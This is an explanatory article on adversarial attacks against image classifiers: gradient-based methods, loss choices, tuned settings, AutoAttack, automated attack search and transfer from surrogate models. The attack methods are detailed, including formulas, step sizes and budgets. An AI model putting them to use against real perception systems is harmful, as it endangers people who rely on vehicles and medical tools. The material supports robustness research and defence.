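# Adversarial attacks tuned to a target neural network, and what they mean for systems on which human safety depends

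## What is an adversarial attack, and what does it mean to tune one?

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to a machine-learning model's input that makes the model give a wrong answer. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. In the best-known cases, the input is a photograph and the change is too faint for a person to notice, but a model that had identified the object correctly now misidentifies it, often with high confidence. Around 2004, spammers did something similar when they padded their messages with harmless words to get past e-mail filters. Since 2013, much of the research has concerned neural networks, which now interpret camera images for vehicles and robots, and scans for hospitals.

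Faint changes like these almost never arise by chance. The attacker computes them, usually for one particular network. Tuning an attack means fitting that computation more closely to the network, which makes the attack stronger.

### The attack as a search

A classifier takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a picture, and returns a score for each possible answer. The scores depend on the classifier's parameters, often many millions of numbers set during training. Training uses a loss, a single number that measures how wrong an answer is. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. The training program computes the gradient of the loss, which is how fast the loss would rise or fall with a small change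 in each parameter. It then adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times.

An attacker can run the same machinery the other way. The parameters stay as they are. The attacker takes the gradient with respect to the input and shifts the input in the direction that raises the loss. Written out, the attack is a search for

$$\delta^{*}=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|_{\infty}\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_{\theta}(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

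In this formula, $x$ is the original input, $y$ is its correct answer and $\delta$ is the change the attacker adds. The network is $f$, with parameters $\theta$, and $L$ is the loss. The expression $\|\delta\|_{\infty}$ is the largest change to any single number in the input, and $\varepsilon$, the perturbation budget, is the limit on that change. "Arg max" means the change within the budget that gives the highest loss.

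An attacker can also look for the smallest change that produces an error, without fixing a budget beforehand. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give both versions as accepted measures of robustness, but add that nobody can normally compute either exactly. The loss of a neural network has many separate peaks, and a search that climbs one may miss a higher one nearby. An attack can therefore fail even when a harmful change exists. For the same reason, robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still answers correctly under attack, is an optimistic figure that a better-tuned attack can lower but not raise.

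The search is useful even where an attacker is unlikely. Suppose a system fails once in a billion random situations. Carlini and colleagues point out that a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, whereas a search for the worst case may find it quickly.

### What the attacker wants, can do and knows

An attack's results mean little without a threat model, a statement of the attacker's goal, capability and knowledge.

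An attacker may want to cause any error at all, or one error in particular. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) defines both kinds of attack, using $C(x)$ for the classifier's answer. An untargeted attack needs $C(x^{adv}) \neq y$, where $y$ is the correct answer, and a targeted attack needs $C(x^{adv}) = y^{*}$, where $y^{*}$ is a wrong answer that the attacker has chosen. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that meet the stated goal, so it will usually look higher for untargeted attacks than for targeted attacks on the same model. These definitions don't cover motive, and Carlini and colleagues remark that attackers may have little financial motive to harm self-driving cars, even though researchers often use that example.

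Capability covers what the attacker may alter and by how much. A limit on how much each pixel can change is convenient for computation, but few real attackers work under one. Someone disguising a malicious program, for instance, can change it freely as long as it still runs. Carlini and colleagues concede that pixel limits are a poor match for real threats, but defend them as a minimum test because a model that fails under tiny changes will almost certainly fail under looser, more realistic limits.

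In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's parameters. In a black-box attack, the parameters are hidden, and the attacker works from the model's outputs or from a surrogate model, which the attacker owns and uses in place of the target. An adversarial example made on the surrogate may also fool the target, which is called transfer. Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume a white-box attacker. They follow Kerckhoffs' principle, a nineteenth-century rule of cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows its design and lacks only the key. A model that withstands every white-box attack within a budget also withstands every black-box attack within it, but a model that withstands every black-box attack may still be vulnerable to a white-box attack within the same budget.

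An attacker's knowledge of the defence matters as much as knowledge of the network's parameters. A static attack is fixed before the attacker knows the defence, while an adaptive attack is redesigned for the defence it faces. Recent surveys of systems that act in the physical world treat this difference as decisive. According to *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), testing a fixed perturbation on a fixed defence cannot support a claim of robustness against an attacker who knows the defence or can keep trying. *Physical AI* (2026) urges caution in comparing success rates obtained under different threat models, because they measure different risks.

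All of these attacks alter the input to a finished model. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classes retraining the victim model as a different attack, model poisoning, and tampering with its training data as another, data poisoning.

### Three kinds of tuning

Researchers use the word "tuning" for three activities that demand quite different things of the attacker.

The simplest way to tune an attack is to set the parameters of its search. The attacker decides how many steps the search takes, how long each step is and how many random starting points it tries, without changing the target or the objective. This takes computing time. Carlini and colleagues don't accept that a new defence works just because it withstands attacks at their default settings, since researchers chose those settings against earlier defences and they may work badly on anything else.

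An attacker can also rewrite the objective, the quantity that the search tries to raise or lower. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) describes an early case, in which neural networks that detect malicious PDF files seemed to resist attack much better than simpler classifiers. This was largely because the network's output was almost flat for many malicious files, so the gradient was close to zero and the search stopped after a few steps. Biggio and colleagues added a term to the objective that rewarded resemblance to harmless files, which gave the search a slope to follow, and many more files evaded detection. Nobody had built that flat region as a defence, but some defences create one on purpose or by accident, and an adaptive attacker responds to them in much the same way.

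Retraining a finished attack means starting from one that already works. Some searches produce an object the attacker can reuse. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) describes a single faint pattern that, when added to most natural images, makes a network misclassify them. A printed patch is also reusable, and so is a program that generates perturbations on demand. When the target changes, because its owner has updated it or the attacker has moved on to another product, the attacker can resume the search from the old object. How much work this saves depends on how much the old and new targets have in common.

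### A linear example

A simple linear classifier can show how much an attack gains from being tuned to its target. Its input is a greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels, which gives 10,000 values between 0 and 1. The classifier multiplies each value by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. A positive total means "stop sign" and a negative total means "no stop sign". This picture scores 0.5. The attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.01, which is less than three steps on the usual scale of 256 grey levels.

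An attacker who knows the weights lowers each pixel whose weight is positive and raises each pixel whose weight is negative. Each change takes 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 off the score. The 10,000 reductions add up to 1.0, so the score drops from 0.5 to −0.5 and the classifier no longer detects the stop sign.

Suppose the attacker instead chooses the direction for each pixel by tossing a coin. Each pixel still moves the score by 0.0001, up or down, but the contributions mostly cancel. The typical size of such a sum grows with the square root of the number of terms, so the score moves by about √10,000 × 0.0001 = 0.01, which is too little to change the classifier's answer.

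Suppose finally that the attacker cannot see the weights but has trained a surrogate whose weights agree in sign with the target's for 60% of the pixels. Then 6,000 contributions move the score in the intended direction and 4,000 move it the other way. The difference of 2,000 contributions changes the score by 0.2.

| How the attacker chooses the directions | Change in score at a budget of 0.01 | Budget needed to change the score by 0.5 |
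|---|---|---|
| From the target's own weights | 1.0 | 0.005 |
| From a surrogate with 60% of the signs right | 0.2 | 0.025 |
| At random | about 0.01 | about 0.5 |

With $n$ inputs, weights of size $m$ and a budget of $\varepsilon$, the tuned change moves the score by $\varepsilon m n$ and the random change by about $\varepsilon m\sqrt{n}$. Tuning therefore multiplies the effect by $\sqrt{n}$, which is 100 in this example and 1,000 for a picture with a million pixels. A change tuned on a surrogate that gets a share $p$ of the signs right moves the score by $\varepsilon m n(2p-1)$. This is zero at 50% agreement, but at 60% it is already 20 times the effect of random noise in this example, and an attacker can make up the rest with a larger budget. Real networks are not linear, so these ratios do not carry over to them unchanged.

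### Where the idea came from

In a 2013 paper, Biggio and colleagues set out most of what later work took for granted. They treated an attack as a gradient-based search within a distance limit, described the attacker by goal, knowledge and capability, and used a surrogate, which is a model the attacker trains to stand in for the target. They attacked detectors that identified malicious PDF files by counting keywords. Removing material can break a PDF, so they allowed the attacker only to add it. Five to ten additions were almost always enough to get a malicious file past a linear detector. In a second scenario, the attacker knew which keywords the detector counted and what type of classifier it was, but had neither its parameters nor its training data. The attacker could still submit files to the detector and use its answers to label training data for a surrogate. With a surrogate trained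 on just 100 files, the attack succeeded only slightly less often than in the first scenario.

The term "adversarial examples" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013). The researchers looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network assign it to a class they had chosen. They made a well-known image classifier label a variety of pictures as ostriches. On handwritten digits, tuned changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced a small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise more than fifteen times as large made the digits hardly readable, but half of them were still classified correctly.

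They also tested the examples made for each of six digit classifiers on the other five. Between 2% and 87% fooled the other classifier, depending on the pair. Some of the middling figures are weak evidence, since one of the six already misclassified about 21% of clean training images. But examples tuned to the parameters of one two-layer network fooled a larger network of the same type 6.6% of the time, while larger random noise never did.

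### Why such inputs exist, and why they transfer

Researchers still dispute why adversarial attacks work. The dispute matters for tuning because it concerns how much an attacker can achieve without the target's parameters.

Szegedy and colleagues pictured adversarial examples as small "pockets" in the space of possible inputs, too rare for random sampling to hit. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) objected in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that if the pockets are accidents of one network's complicated shape, they don't explain why a separately trained network errs at the same points and often gives the same wrong answer. They proposed instead that networks are vulnerable because they are too simple. Designers choose components that behave almost linearly because such networks are easier to train, and in a nearly linear model with many inputs, the arithmetic of the stop-sign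 example applies. The effect of a change then depends mainly on its direction and little on the exact point where it is applied. On this account, two networks that learn the same task end up with similar weights, so changes in similar directions fool both.

Goodfellow and colleagues give respectable evidence for their explanation. When they moved an image steadily along the gradient's signs, wrong answers filled long unbroken stretches, which suggests that adversarial examples do not sit in scattered pockets. When a deep network and a plain linear classifier both misread an adversarial example, they agreed on the wrong digit 84.6% of the time. Random noise, which does little for an attacker, also did little as a defense. A network trained on noise of the full budget still misread 86.2% or 90.4% of adversarial digits, depending on the kind of noise, compared with 89.4% for an ordinary network.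 Goodfellow and colleagues did not claim to have explained every shared mistake.

Later measurements contradicted the literal form of the linear account. A common type of neural network is exactly linear within small regions of its input space and bends at the borders between them. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a method for locating those borders along a line. It also reports that an image and its adversarial counterpart lie in different regions, with more bends between them than along a comparable random line. The networks are therefore not linear between the two images, where the theory assumes they are. This seems to be a bigger problem for the theory than for the attack. A function can bend many times along a path and still increase the whole way, and the simple attack that Goodfellow and colleagues derived from their theory does work.

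In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) offer a different kind of answer, based on the data. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number. If the two possible labels are $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful when it agrees with the label on average, meaning $\mathbb{E}[y\cdot f(x)] > 0$. It is robust if this remains true after an attacker has changed each input in the worst permitted way, meaning $\mathbb{E}[\min_{\delta}\, y\cdot f(x+\delta)] > 0$. The researchers claim that ordinary image collections contain many features that are useful but not robust. These are faint patterns that help tell a dog from a cat, but people cannot see them and a small change can reverse them. Training rewards only accuracy, so networks learn these patterns along with ears and tails.

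Ilyas and colleagues tested the claim on training pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They used a trained network to alter each picture slightly until that network assigned it to a different class, then relabelled the picture with that wrong class. To a person, the new collection looks like ordinary photographs with false labels. They trained a fresh network on it and tested that network on normal, correctly labelled pictures. When the wrong classes were drawn at random, the network reached 63.3% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. In a harsher version, they gave all pictures from the same class the same wrong label, so that relying on visible features would lead to the wrong answer, and the network still reached 43.7%. The network had therefore learned something from the alterations that also holds for real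 photographs. A critic, Gabriel Goh, found that some visible information had leaked into the random version. Such leakage does not easily explain the result of the harsher version, because there visible information could only have lowered the score.

On this account, adversarial examples transfer because networks that learn from similar data pick up similar faint patterns, so a change that reverses a pattern for one network will reverse it for others. Ilyas and colleagues checked this with five network designs. Adversarial examples from the original network most often fooled the designs that had learned most from the relabelled pictures.

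This explanation cannot cover every case, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. Preetum Nakkiran had built adversarial examples that do not transfer to other networks and from which a new network can learn nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular set of weights. Others have questioned whether the features are as useful as ordinary image features. If they were, a network should be able to build good general-purpose representations from them alone. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) applies this test and finds that the features fail it.

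Two papers have also weakened the idea that the patterns mean nothing to people. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of them are small pieces of visible features, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, that a network weights too heavily. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), the researchers averaged the perturbations that several networks produced for the same image. The noise specific to each network cancelled out, and in one case the shape of a frog appeared.

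Researchers still put non-robust features to practical use. In *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) deliberately trained face-recognition networks to rely on them, to stop outsiders from reconstructing the faces in the training data. The share of reconstructions that a separate recogniser could identify fell from 84% to 6.5%, but the networks became easier to fool with adversarial examples. Several existing privacy defences turned out to make the same trade-off, though their designers had not intended it.

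Both kinds of weakness probably exist, in proportions that vary from model to model. An attacker who has the target's parameters can exploit both. An attacker who has only a surrogate can exploit the patterns it shares with the target, but needs the target's outputs to find weaknesses specific to the target's weights.

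## How is an attack tuned when the attacker has the whole model?

An attacker who has the model's parameters can compute the exact gradient at any input, as often as the hardware allows. The attacker still has to decide how far to step, where to start and which quantity to increase or decrease. On some models, these choices change the measured robust accuracy by tens of percentage points.

### From one step to many

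The simplest white-box attack is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues derived from their linear account of adversarial examples. The attacker computes the gradient once and moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x_{adv} = x + \varepsilon\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x),y)\big)$$

The sign function keeps only the plus or minus of each entry in the gradient. For a linear model, a step in the direction of these signs is the best possible change within the budget, and it is the step the attacker took in the stop-sign example. In a real network, the gradient describes the loss only near $x$, so a single long step can land where the loss has fallen again.

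Carlini and Wagner compared the one-step method with a many-step version in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2017). They picked a wrong class at random for each image and tried the one-step method with different limits on how much it could change the image, looking for one that made the network give that class. It succeeded on 42% of handwritten digits, 51% of CIFAR-10 photographs and 2% of images from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes. The many-step version, which took small steps and recomputed the gradient after each one, succeeded on 100% of the digits, 100% of the CIFAR-10 photographs and 99% of the ImageNet images.

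Most researchers now use a form of the many-step method called projected gradient descent. *Jacobian Norm with Selective Input Gradient Regularization* (2022) describes it as a random start followed by repeated updates. With $\alpha$ for the step size, each update is

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big[x_t + \alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x_t),y)\big)\big]$$

The symbol $\Pi$ stands for the projection, which resets any pixel that has changed by more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value to the nearest permitted value.

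The step size and the number of steps have to suit each other. The usual budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or eight of the 255 increments between black and full brightness. With a step size of 2/255, a pixel needs four steps to reach the edge of the budget and eight to cross from one edge to the other, so a run of ten steps has little time to correct a wrong direction. Ten steps of 0.5/255 would never reach the edge. Very long steps make pixels jump back and forth across the best value. Extra steps take more computing time, since each one needs a forward pass to get the model's output and a backward pass to get the gradient. Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2022), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, ran hundreds of attacks for 1,000 steps and found that the vast majority had settled within 100.

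The random start moves the search off the original image, where the loss may be flat or the gradient may lead to a low peak. A restart repeats the whole search from another random point and keeps any success. If one run fools the model on a given image 20% of the time, at least one of ten independent runs will succeed about 89% of the time. Restarts don't help if the search fails from every starting point. In Sheatsley and colleagues' tests, a random start did better in 51 of 83 statistically significant comparisons, but it was a poor choice when the attack could alter only a limited number of pixels, because random noise alters most of them at once.

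### Why the choice of loss matters

A classifier usually turns its raw scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, which takes the exponential of each score and divides by the sum. Suppose there are two classes, and the correct one leads by a score gap of $g$. Its probability is $1/(1+e^{-g})$. The negative logarithm of that probability, the usual training loss, is called cross-entropy and equals $\ln(1+e^{-g})$. The attacker wants to reduce $g$, and the slope of the loss with respect to $g$ has size

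$$\left|\frac{dL}{dg}\right| = \frac{1}{1+e^{g}}$$

A margin loss uses the gap itself, $L=-g$, so its slope always has size 1.

| Score gap $g$ | Slope of cross-entropy | Slope of margin loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.000000002 | 1 |

At a gap of 20, the cross-entropy slope has shrunk to about two billionths. In exact arithmetic, this would not affect an attack that uses only the gradient's signs, because shrinking a number doesn't change its sign. But at this gap, ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds the correct class's probability to exactly 1, which removes the part of the gradient that would lower the correct score. Above a gap of roughly 100, the whole gradient rounds to zero and the search stops.

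Carlini and Wagner, who went on to break defensive distillation, found that earlier attacks had failed against it because their gradients rounded to zero. Training with this defence had raised the average total size of the networks' raw scores from 5.8 to 482.

With more than two classes, the gradients of the two losses also point in different directions. Cross-entropy raises the scores of all the wrong classes, weighted by their current probabilities, while a margin loss concentrates on the wrong class with the highest score. An attacker who needs only one wrong answer will often do better with the margin loss.

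### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner fixed no budget and looked for the smallest change that makes the network give a chosen wrong class $t$. Their best-known version minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\cdot\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z_i(x+\delta) - Z_t(x+\delta),\;0\Big)$$

Here $\|\delta\|_2$ is the straight-line distance between the two images, and $Z_i$ is the raw score for class $i$. The second term measures how far class $t$'s score is below the highest score, and is zero once $t$'s score matches the highest. The constant $c$ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. If $c$ is too small, the search keeps the distance small but never reaches the wrong class, and if it is too large, the search reaches the wrong class with a change larger than it needs to be. On handwritten digits, the attack rarely worked with $c$ below 0.1, while above 1 it always worked but changed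 the image more than necessary.

The right value of $c$ differs from image to image, so the attack searches for it. It runs the whole minimisation with one value, then lowers $c$ after a success or raises it after a failure before the next round. Carlini and Wagner allowed 20 rounds of 10,000 steps in their comparison of objectives, or up to 200,000 gradient steps per image. In 70% of cases, the smallest $c$ that worked gave a change within 5% of the best they could find, and in 98% of cases it was within 30%.

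They tried seven versions of the second term. Two differed only in that one used softmax probabilities and the other used raw scores. With randomly chosen target classes, the version with probabilities succeeded on 44% of digits and the version with raw scores on 100%. For the hardest target class, the figures were 18% and 100%. Probabilities did worse because their slope changes so much during the search. For one objective based on probabilities, the average slope was about a millionth at the original image and one half at the nearest adversarial example, so a constant large enough to start the search is far too large by the end.

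The finished attacks found adversarial examples with two to ten times less distortion than the best earlier methods, measured by either straight-line distance or the number of altered pixels. On ImageNet, changing only the lowest bit of each pixel value was enough to make the network assign any chosen label.

Later tests did not support Carlini and Wagner's method of keeping pixel values between 0 and 1, which was to write each pixel as $\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh w+1)$ and search over $w$. Sheatsley and colleagues found 86 statistically significant comparisons involving this method, and attacks did better without it in all 86. Carlini and Wagner's own results had already shown almost no difference between it and simple clipping with their best objective.

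### AutoAttack and the case for fixed settings

A badly chosen setting can make a defence look strong by accident, especially when its designers also choose the attack.

AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020, was meant to prevent this. It runs four attacks with settings that stay the same for every model. Pan, Wu and colleagues, in *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* (2025), scored the four separately on two CIFAR-10 networks that had undergone adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples:

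| Attack | How it searches | Robust accuracy, network A | Robust accuracy, network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | Gradient steps on cross-entropy | 70.36% | 70.05% |
| APGD-DLR | Gradient steps on a rescaled margin loss | 67.78% | 67.35% |
| FAB | Looks for the smallest change that alters the answer | 68.26% | 67.81% |
| Square Attack | Random trial changes, without gradients | 74.05% | 73.73% |
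| All four together | An image counts as broken if any attack breaks it | 67.73% | 67.31% |

APGD (automatic projected gradient descent) replaces the fixed step size with a rule that halves the step depending on how the loss is progressing, so it makes large moves early and small ones later. It also uses momentum to smooth out zigzags. With the setting that Sheatsley and colleagues give, each move combines three quarters of the new step with one quarter of the previous movement.

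The rescaled margin loss is the gap between the scores of the correct class and its strongest rival, divided by the difference between the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by 100 scales both parts of the fraction equally and leaves the loss unchanged, so inflated scores can't stall the search. On both networks, accuracy was about 2.6 points lower under APGD-DLR than under APGD-CE. Part of that difference may come from extra computation, because APGD-DLR also used about 1.7 times as many forward passes. The other attacks lowered the combined accuracy by only about 0.05 points on these networks. They are included in case a model's gradients are misleading.

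Fixed settings made results comparable, and RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, adopted AutoAttack as its standard test. Yao, Bielik and colleagues report in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) that AutoAttack cut the robustness first reported for many defences by up to 10%. But AutoAttack is a static attack, and it is slow. Pan and colleagues needed 114.6 and 177.0 hours on one graphics processor to test the two models at the top of the CIFAR-10 ranking.

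### Searching over attacks

Yao and colleagues tried to automate the work of an expert who adapts an attack to a model. Their program first tries altering a copy of the network, by removing layers or replacing a layer that gives no useful gradient with a smooth approximation. It computes adversarial examples on this copy and checks them on the real model. Then it chooses among eight basic attacks, their settings and a range of losses. It tests 64 candidates on 100 images, keeps the best quarter, doubles the number of images and repeats until one candidate is left. A second search looks for an attack that works on the images the first attack did not work on, and a third search does the same for the images that remain.

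They ran the program on 24 defended models. On ten of them, it produced between 3.0 and 50.8 percentage points more adversarial examples than AutoAttack. On the other 14, the attacks it found were similar in strength to AutoAttack and typically ran twice as fast. Five of the 24 were highly ranked models that relied on adversarial training, and their robust accuracy never fell by more than 0.08 points.

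The program can only recombine what its designers put into it. Against one defence that tries to detect adversarial examples, it reduced robust accuracy to 3.07%, while an attack experts built by hand reduced it to 0%. The program had selected a rather weak attack, which evaded the detector because it did not produce suspiciously confident answers.

Sheatsley and colleagues tested all 576 attacks that can be made by combining four losses, three ways of weighting pixels, three distance measures, four rules for taking steps and two optional devices. Only eight were already known. On ordinary networks that read handwritten digits, they compared how large a change each attack needed to push accuracy below 1%. The best new attack needed a change 50% smaller than the best previously known attack when measured by straight-line distance, 41% smaller by the number of altered pixels, and 8% smaller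 by the largest change to any pixel. The last figure is probably small because earlier researchers had put most of their effort into attacks limited by that measure.

No single attack was best in every case. When changes to images of handwritten digits were measured by straight-line distance, the ten best attacks on the ordinary network had a median rank of 445 out of 576 on the adversarially trained one. An attack tuned on an ordinary model may therefore be a poor test of a robust model, even for the same task.

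The results also conflict on which loss to use. Sheatsley and colleagues found that on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, cross-entropy beat the rescaled margin loss in 96% of paired comparisons. They suggest that an attack works better when it uses the same loss as the training did. Yao and colleagues, whose program chose cross-entropy less often than margin losses, suggest instead that training against cross-entropy attacks hardens a model to that loss. Pan and colleagues' measurements support Yao's view, because the cross-entropy attack failed on more images. The disagreement may come partly from how the attacks were scored. Sheatsley and colleagues rank attacks by how quickly accuracy falls across all budgets, and some of their rankings also count computing time. The direct measurements are a better guide to robust accuracy at one stated budget.

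Pan and colleagues also built an attack that temporarily exceeds the budget, which is meant to help the search get past poor local maxima that would trap it inside the permitted region. With a budget of 8/255, the first phase takes 30 steps of size 4/255 and initially lets pixels move up to 12/255 from their original values. After ten steps, the limit returns to 8/255, and ten steps later the attack briefly pulls every pixel to within 4/255 of its original value. The next phase uses half the step size. At every step, the attack clips a copy of the image to the 8/255 budget and checks whether that copy fools the model.

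On 95 of 105 robust models, this attack found more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, and it needed on average 38 times fewer forward passes and 16 times fewer backward passes. The gains in strength were small. Robust accuracy fell from 73.71% to 73.59% on the highest-ranked CIFAR-10 model, and the largest drop among the 50 models with published results was 0.71 points. With otherwise identical settings, the attack was nearly as strong without the relaxed budget, so relaxing the budget accounts for little of the speed.

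Pan and colleagues also checked whether AutoAttack would have matched their attack with more restarts. On one model, their attack broke 18 images that AutoAttack had missed, so they ran AutoAttack on those images with 100 different random seeds. It failed on ten of the images in every run. On the other eight, it succeeded in between 5% and 47% of runs.

### Attacks built on the model's sensitivities

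The gradient of a loss gives one number per pixel value. An attacker with the parameters can also compute the Jacobian, a table that shows how fast the score of every class changes with every input value. Its size is a problem, because a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values, so with 1,000 classes the table has about 268 million entries. An early attack used these rates to search for the best pair of pixels to change at each step. Carlini and Wagner estimated that this search would take about $2^{36}$ operations per step on ImageNet, and they recorded the attack as failing there.

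RisingAttacK, which a team at North Carolina State University presented in 2025, also works from the target's sensitivities. According to PCtipp's *RisingAttacK*, a Swiss computer magazine article, the program first identifies all the visual features in an image and works out which matter most for the attacker's goal. It then calculates how sensitive the network is to changes in those features, and alters the image slightly where the response is strongest. The image looks the same to a person, but the network may no longer detect a clearly visible car. The team claims the method works on all common computer-vision systems. The article gives no success rates or budgets, so it offers no evidence that RisingAttacK is stronger than a well-tuned projected gradient attack.

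Sensitivities describe small changes, so they are much less reliable when the attacker may alter only a few pixels but can set those to any value. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) reports a test of this on two adversarially trained ImageNet networks, using the 0.1% of pixels that the gradient ranked as most worth changing. The gradient predicted that changing one of them would cut the correct class's lead by 0.07 to 0.08 on average, but the lead grew by 0.02 to 0.05. The gradient was much better at predicting which of the pixels already changed could be restored without weakening the attack much.

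The researchers designed their attack around these findings. It draws candidate pixels at random, with the odds weighted by the gradient, and sets each to black or full brightness in every colour channel according to the gradient's sign. It then runs a forward pass and keeps the change only if it helped. When the researchers let the attack keep every change, it failed on between 11.5 and 29.2 percentage points more of the CIFAR-10 images.

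The standard test for such attacks combines three methods. This single attack was within one point of the combination or stronger in 17 of 18 main settings, and significantly stronger in eight. It needed less than half of the combination's maximum computation.

### How much robust accuracy tuning removes

The table shows how the share of images that withstand an attack changes when a better-tuned attack replaces a weaker one. Images that the model misclassified before the attack do not count as withstanding it.

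| Model | Weaker attack | Better-tuned attack | Images that withstand the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet network, random target class | One gradient-sign step | Many gradient-sign steps | 98% → 1% |
| Adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network | APGD-CE | Constraint relaxation | 70.36% → 67.55% |
| Five adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks | AutoAttack | Automated search | At most 0.08 points lower |
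| Adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that also hides its gradient | AutoAttack | Automated search, 30 seconds per image | 64.91% → 17.70% |
| CIFAR-10 network trained against one few-pixel attack | That same attack | The 2026 few-pixel attack | 75.0% → 34.8% |

On an ordinary network, a many-step attack with default settings already succeeds almost every time, so further tuning mainly makes the change to the input smaller. On ImageNet, when any wrong answer counted as success, Carlini and Wagner's attack changed images by about a third as much as an earlier method did, measured by straight-line distance.

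On networks that rely on adversarial training alone, replacing a cross-entropy attack with the best available one lowers accuracy by about three points. Most of the drop comes from changing the loss and aiming at several wrong classes. Attacks stronger than AutoAttack usually lower accuracy by only about another tenth of a point. The attack's settings matter more against other kinds of defence. Yao and colleagues compared four common attacks at their default settings with the same attacks using settings chosen by search. On a varied group of defended models, the tuned attacks were on average 5.5% stronger than the best of the four defaults.

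Several strong attacks can agree on a robust accuracy that is far too high. For the network with the hidden gradient, AutoAttack measured 64.91%, and the automated search measured 63.56% with its normal limit of three seconds per image. When Yao and colleagues raised the limit to 30 seconds, robust accuracy fell to 17.70%, which showed that both earlier attacks had missed many adversarial examples. There is more reason to trust the agreement for the five highly ranked models, since no one has reported a similar collapse on them and their designers changed only the training. But all the attacks that the program found for those models were variants of APGD, so they are not fully independent confirmation.

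The few-pixel results also show how much robust accuracy depends on the attacker's budget. In *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, five CIFAR-10 networks had learned to withstand small changes to every pixel. When the attacker could instead set 20 of the 1,024 pixels to any value, between 3.1% and 8.5% of images withstood the attack.

### Why the settings need their own data

Someone who tries many settings and reports the best result has partly selected for luck. Suppose nine settings are equally good, and each succeeds on half of all images. On a test of 1,000 images, chance moves each measured rate by about 1.6 percentage points. If the nine results were independent, the best would look about 2.3 points better than it is. Settings tested on the same images tend to succeed and fail together, so the real inflation would be smaller, but many published improvements are also smaller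 than 2.3 points. For example, a gain of 0.1 points on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 is a difference of ten images.

If any setting fools the model on an image within the budget, the model is vulnerable on that image, even if the attacker found the setting by luck. An evaluator who only wants to know how many of the tested images are vulnerable can therefore count an image as vulnerable if any setting succeeds on it. Luck does bias claims about new images and claims that one attack is stronger than another.

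The 2026 few-pixel attack was tuned and scored on separate images, which avoids this problem. The researchers chose its settings on the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images and the first 500 ImageNet validation images, then computed the final scores on other images. They picked three of the settings from nine variants tested on two ImageNet networks. Those three settings improved the attack about as much on the new images as on the tuning images, including on three networks not used to choose them.

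## How is an attack tuned when the model is hidden?

An attacker who lacks the target's parameters cannot compute its gradient. The attacker can instead build an adversarial example on a surrogate model and hope it transfers to the target, or query the target and adjust the inputs based on its outputs. A transfer attack needs no contact with the target before the final attempt, whereas the target's owner can see every query.

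*SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), by Suya, Suri and colleagues, sorts 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers by the access and data the attacker is assumed to have. The categories depend on whether the attacker can query the target, and whether the target returns only a label, scores for the top few classes or scores for all classes. They also depend on how closely the attacker's data resembles the target's training data, and whether there is enough of it to train a useful surrogate.

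Researchers have concentrated on a few of the possible combinations of what a service returns and what data the attacker has. Only one team had explicitly designed an attack for services that return a few top scores, although most commercial services do this. Nobody had studied an attacker with plenty of data that differs from the target's training data, which Suya and colleagues consider perhaps the most realistic case. Someone attacking a medical classifier, for example, can easily download a large collection of ordinary photographs but will rarely have the scans used in training.

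### Why an attack overfits its surrogate

A search on a surrogate also exploits quirks of that network's weights, and those quirks are useless against the target. This is the same problem as overfitting, in which a model memorises its training data and then does badly on new data.

Suya and colleagues tested adversarial examples on the target after every step of the attack. Success on the surrogates reached 100% almost at once, but success on an ordinary target kept rising long afterwards. One attack's success rate on that target rose from below 20% to nearly 80% when it ran for long enough. Against an adversarially trained target, success peaked after about ten steps, although the surrogates' loss kept moving in the attacker's favour until the end of the run. An attacker therefore can't rely on the surrogates' loss or the success rate on them to decide when to stop.

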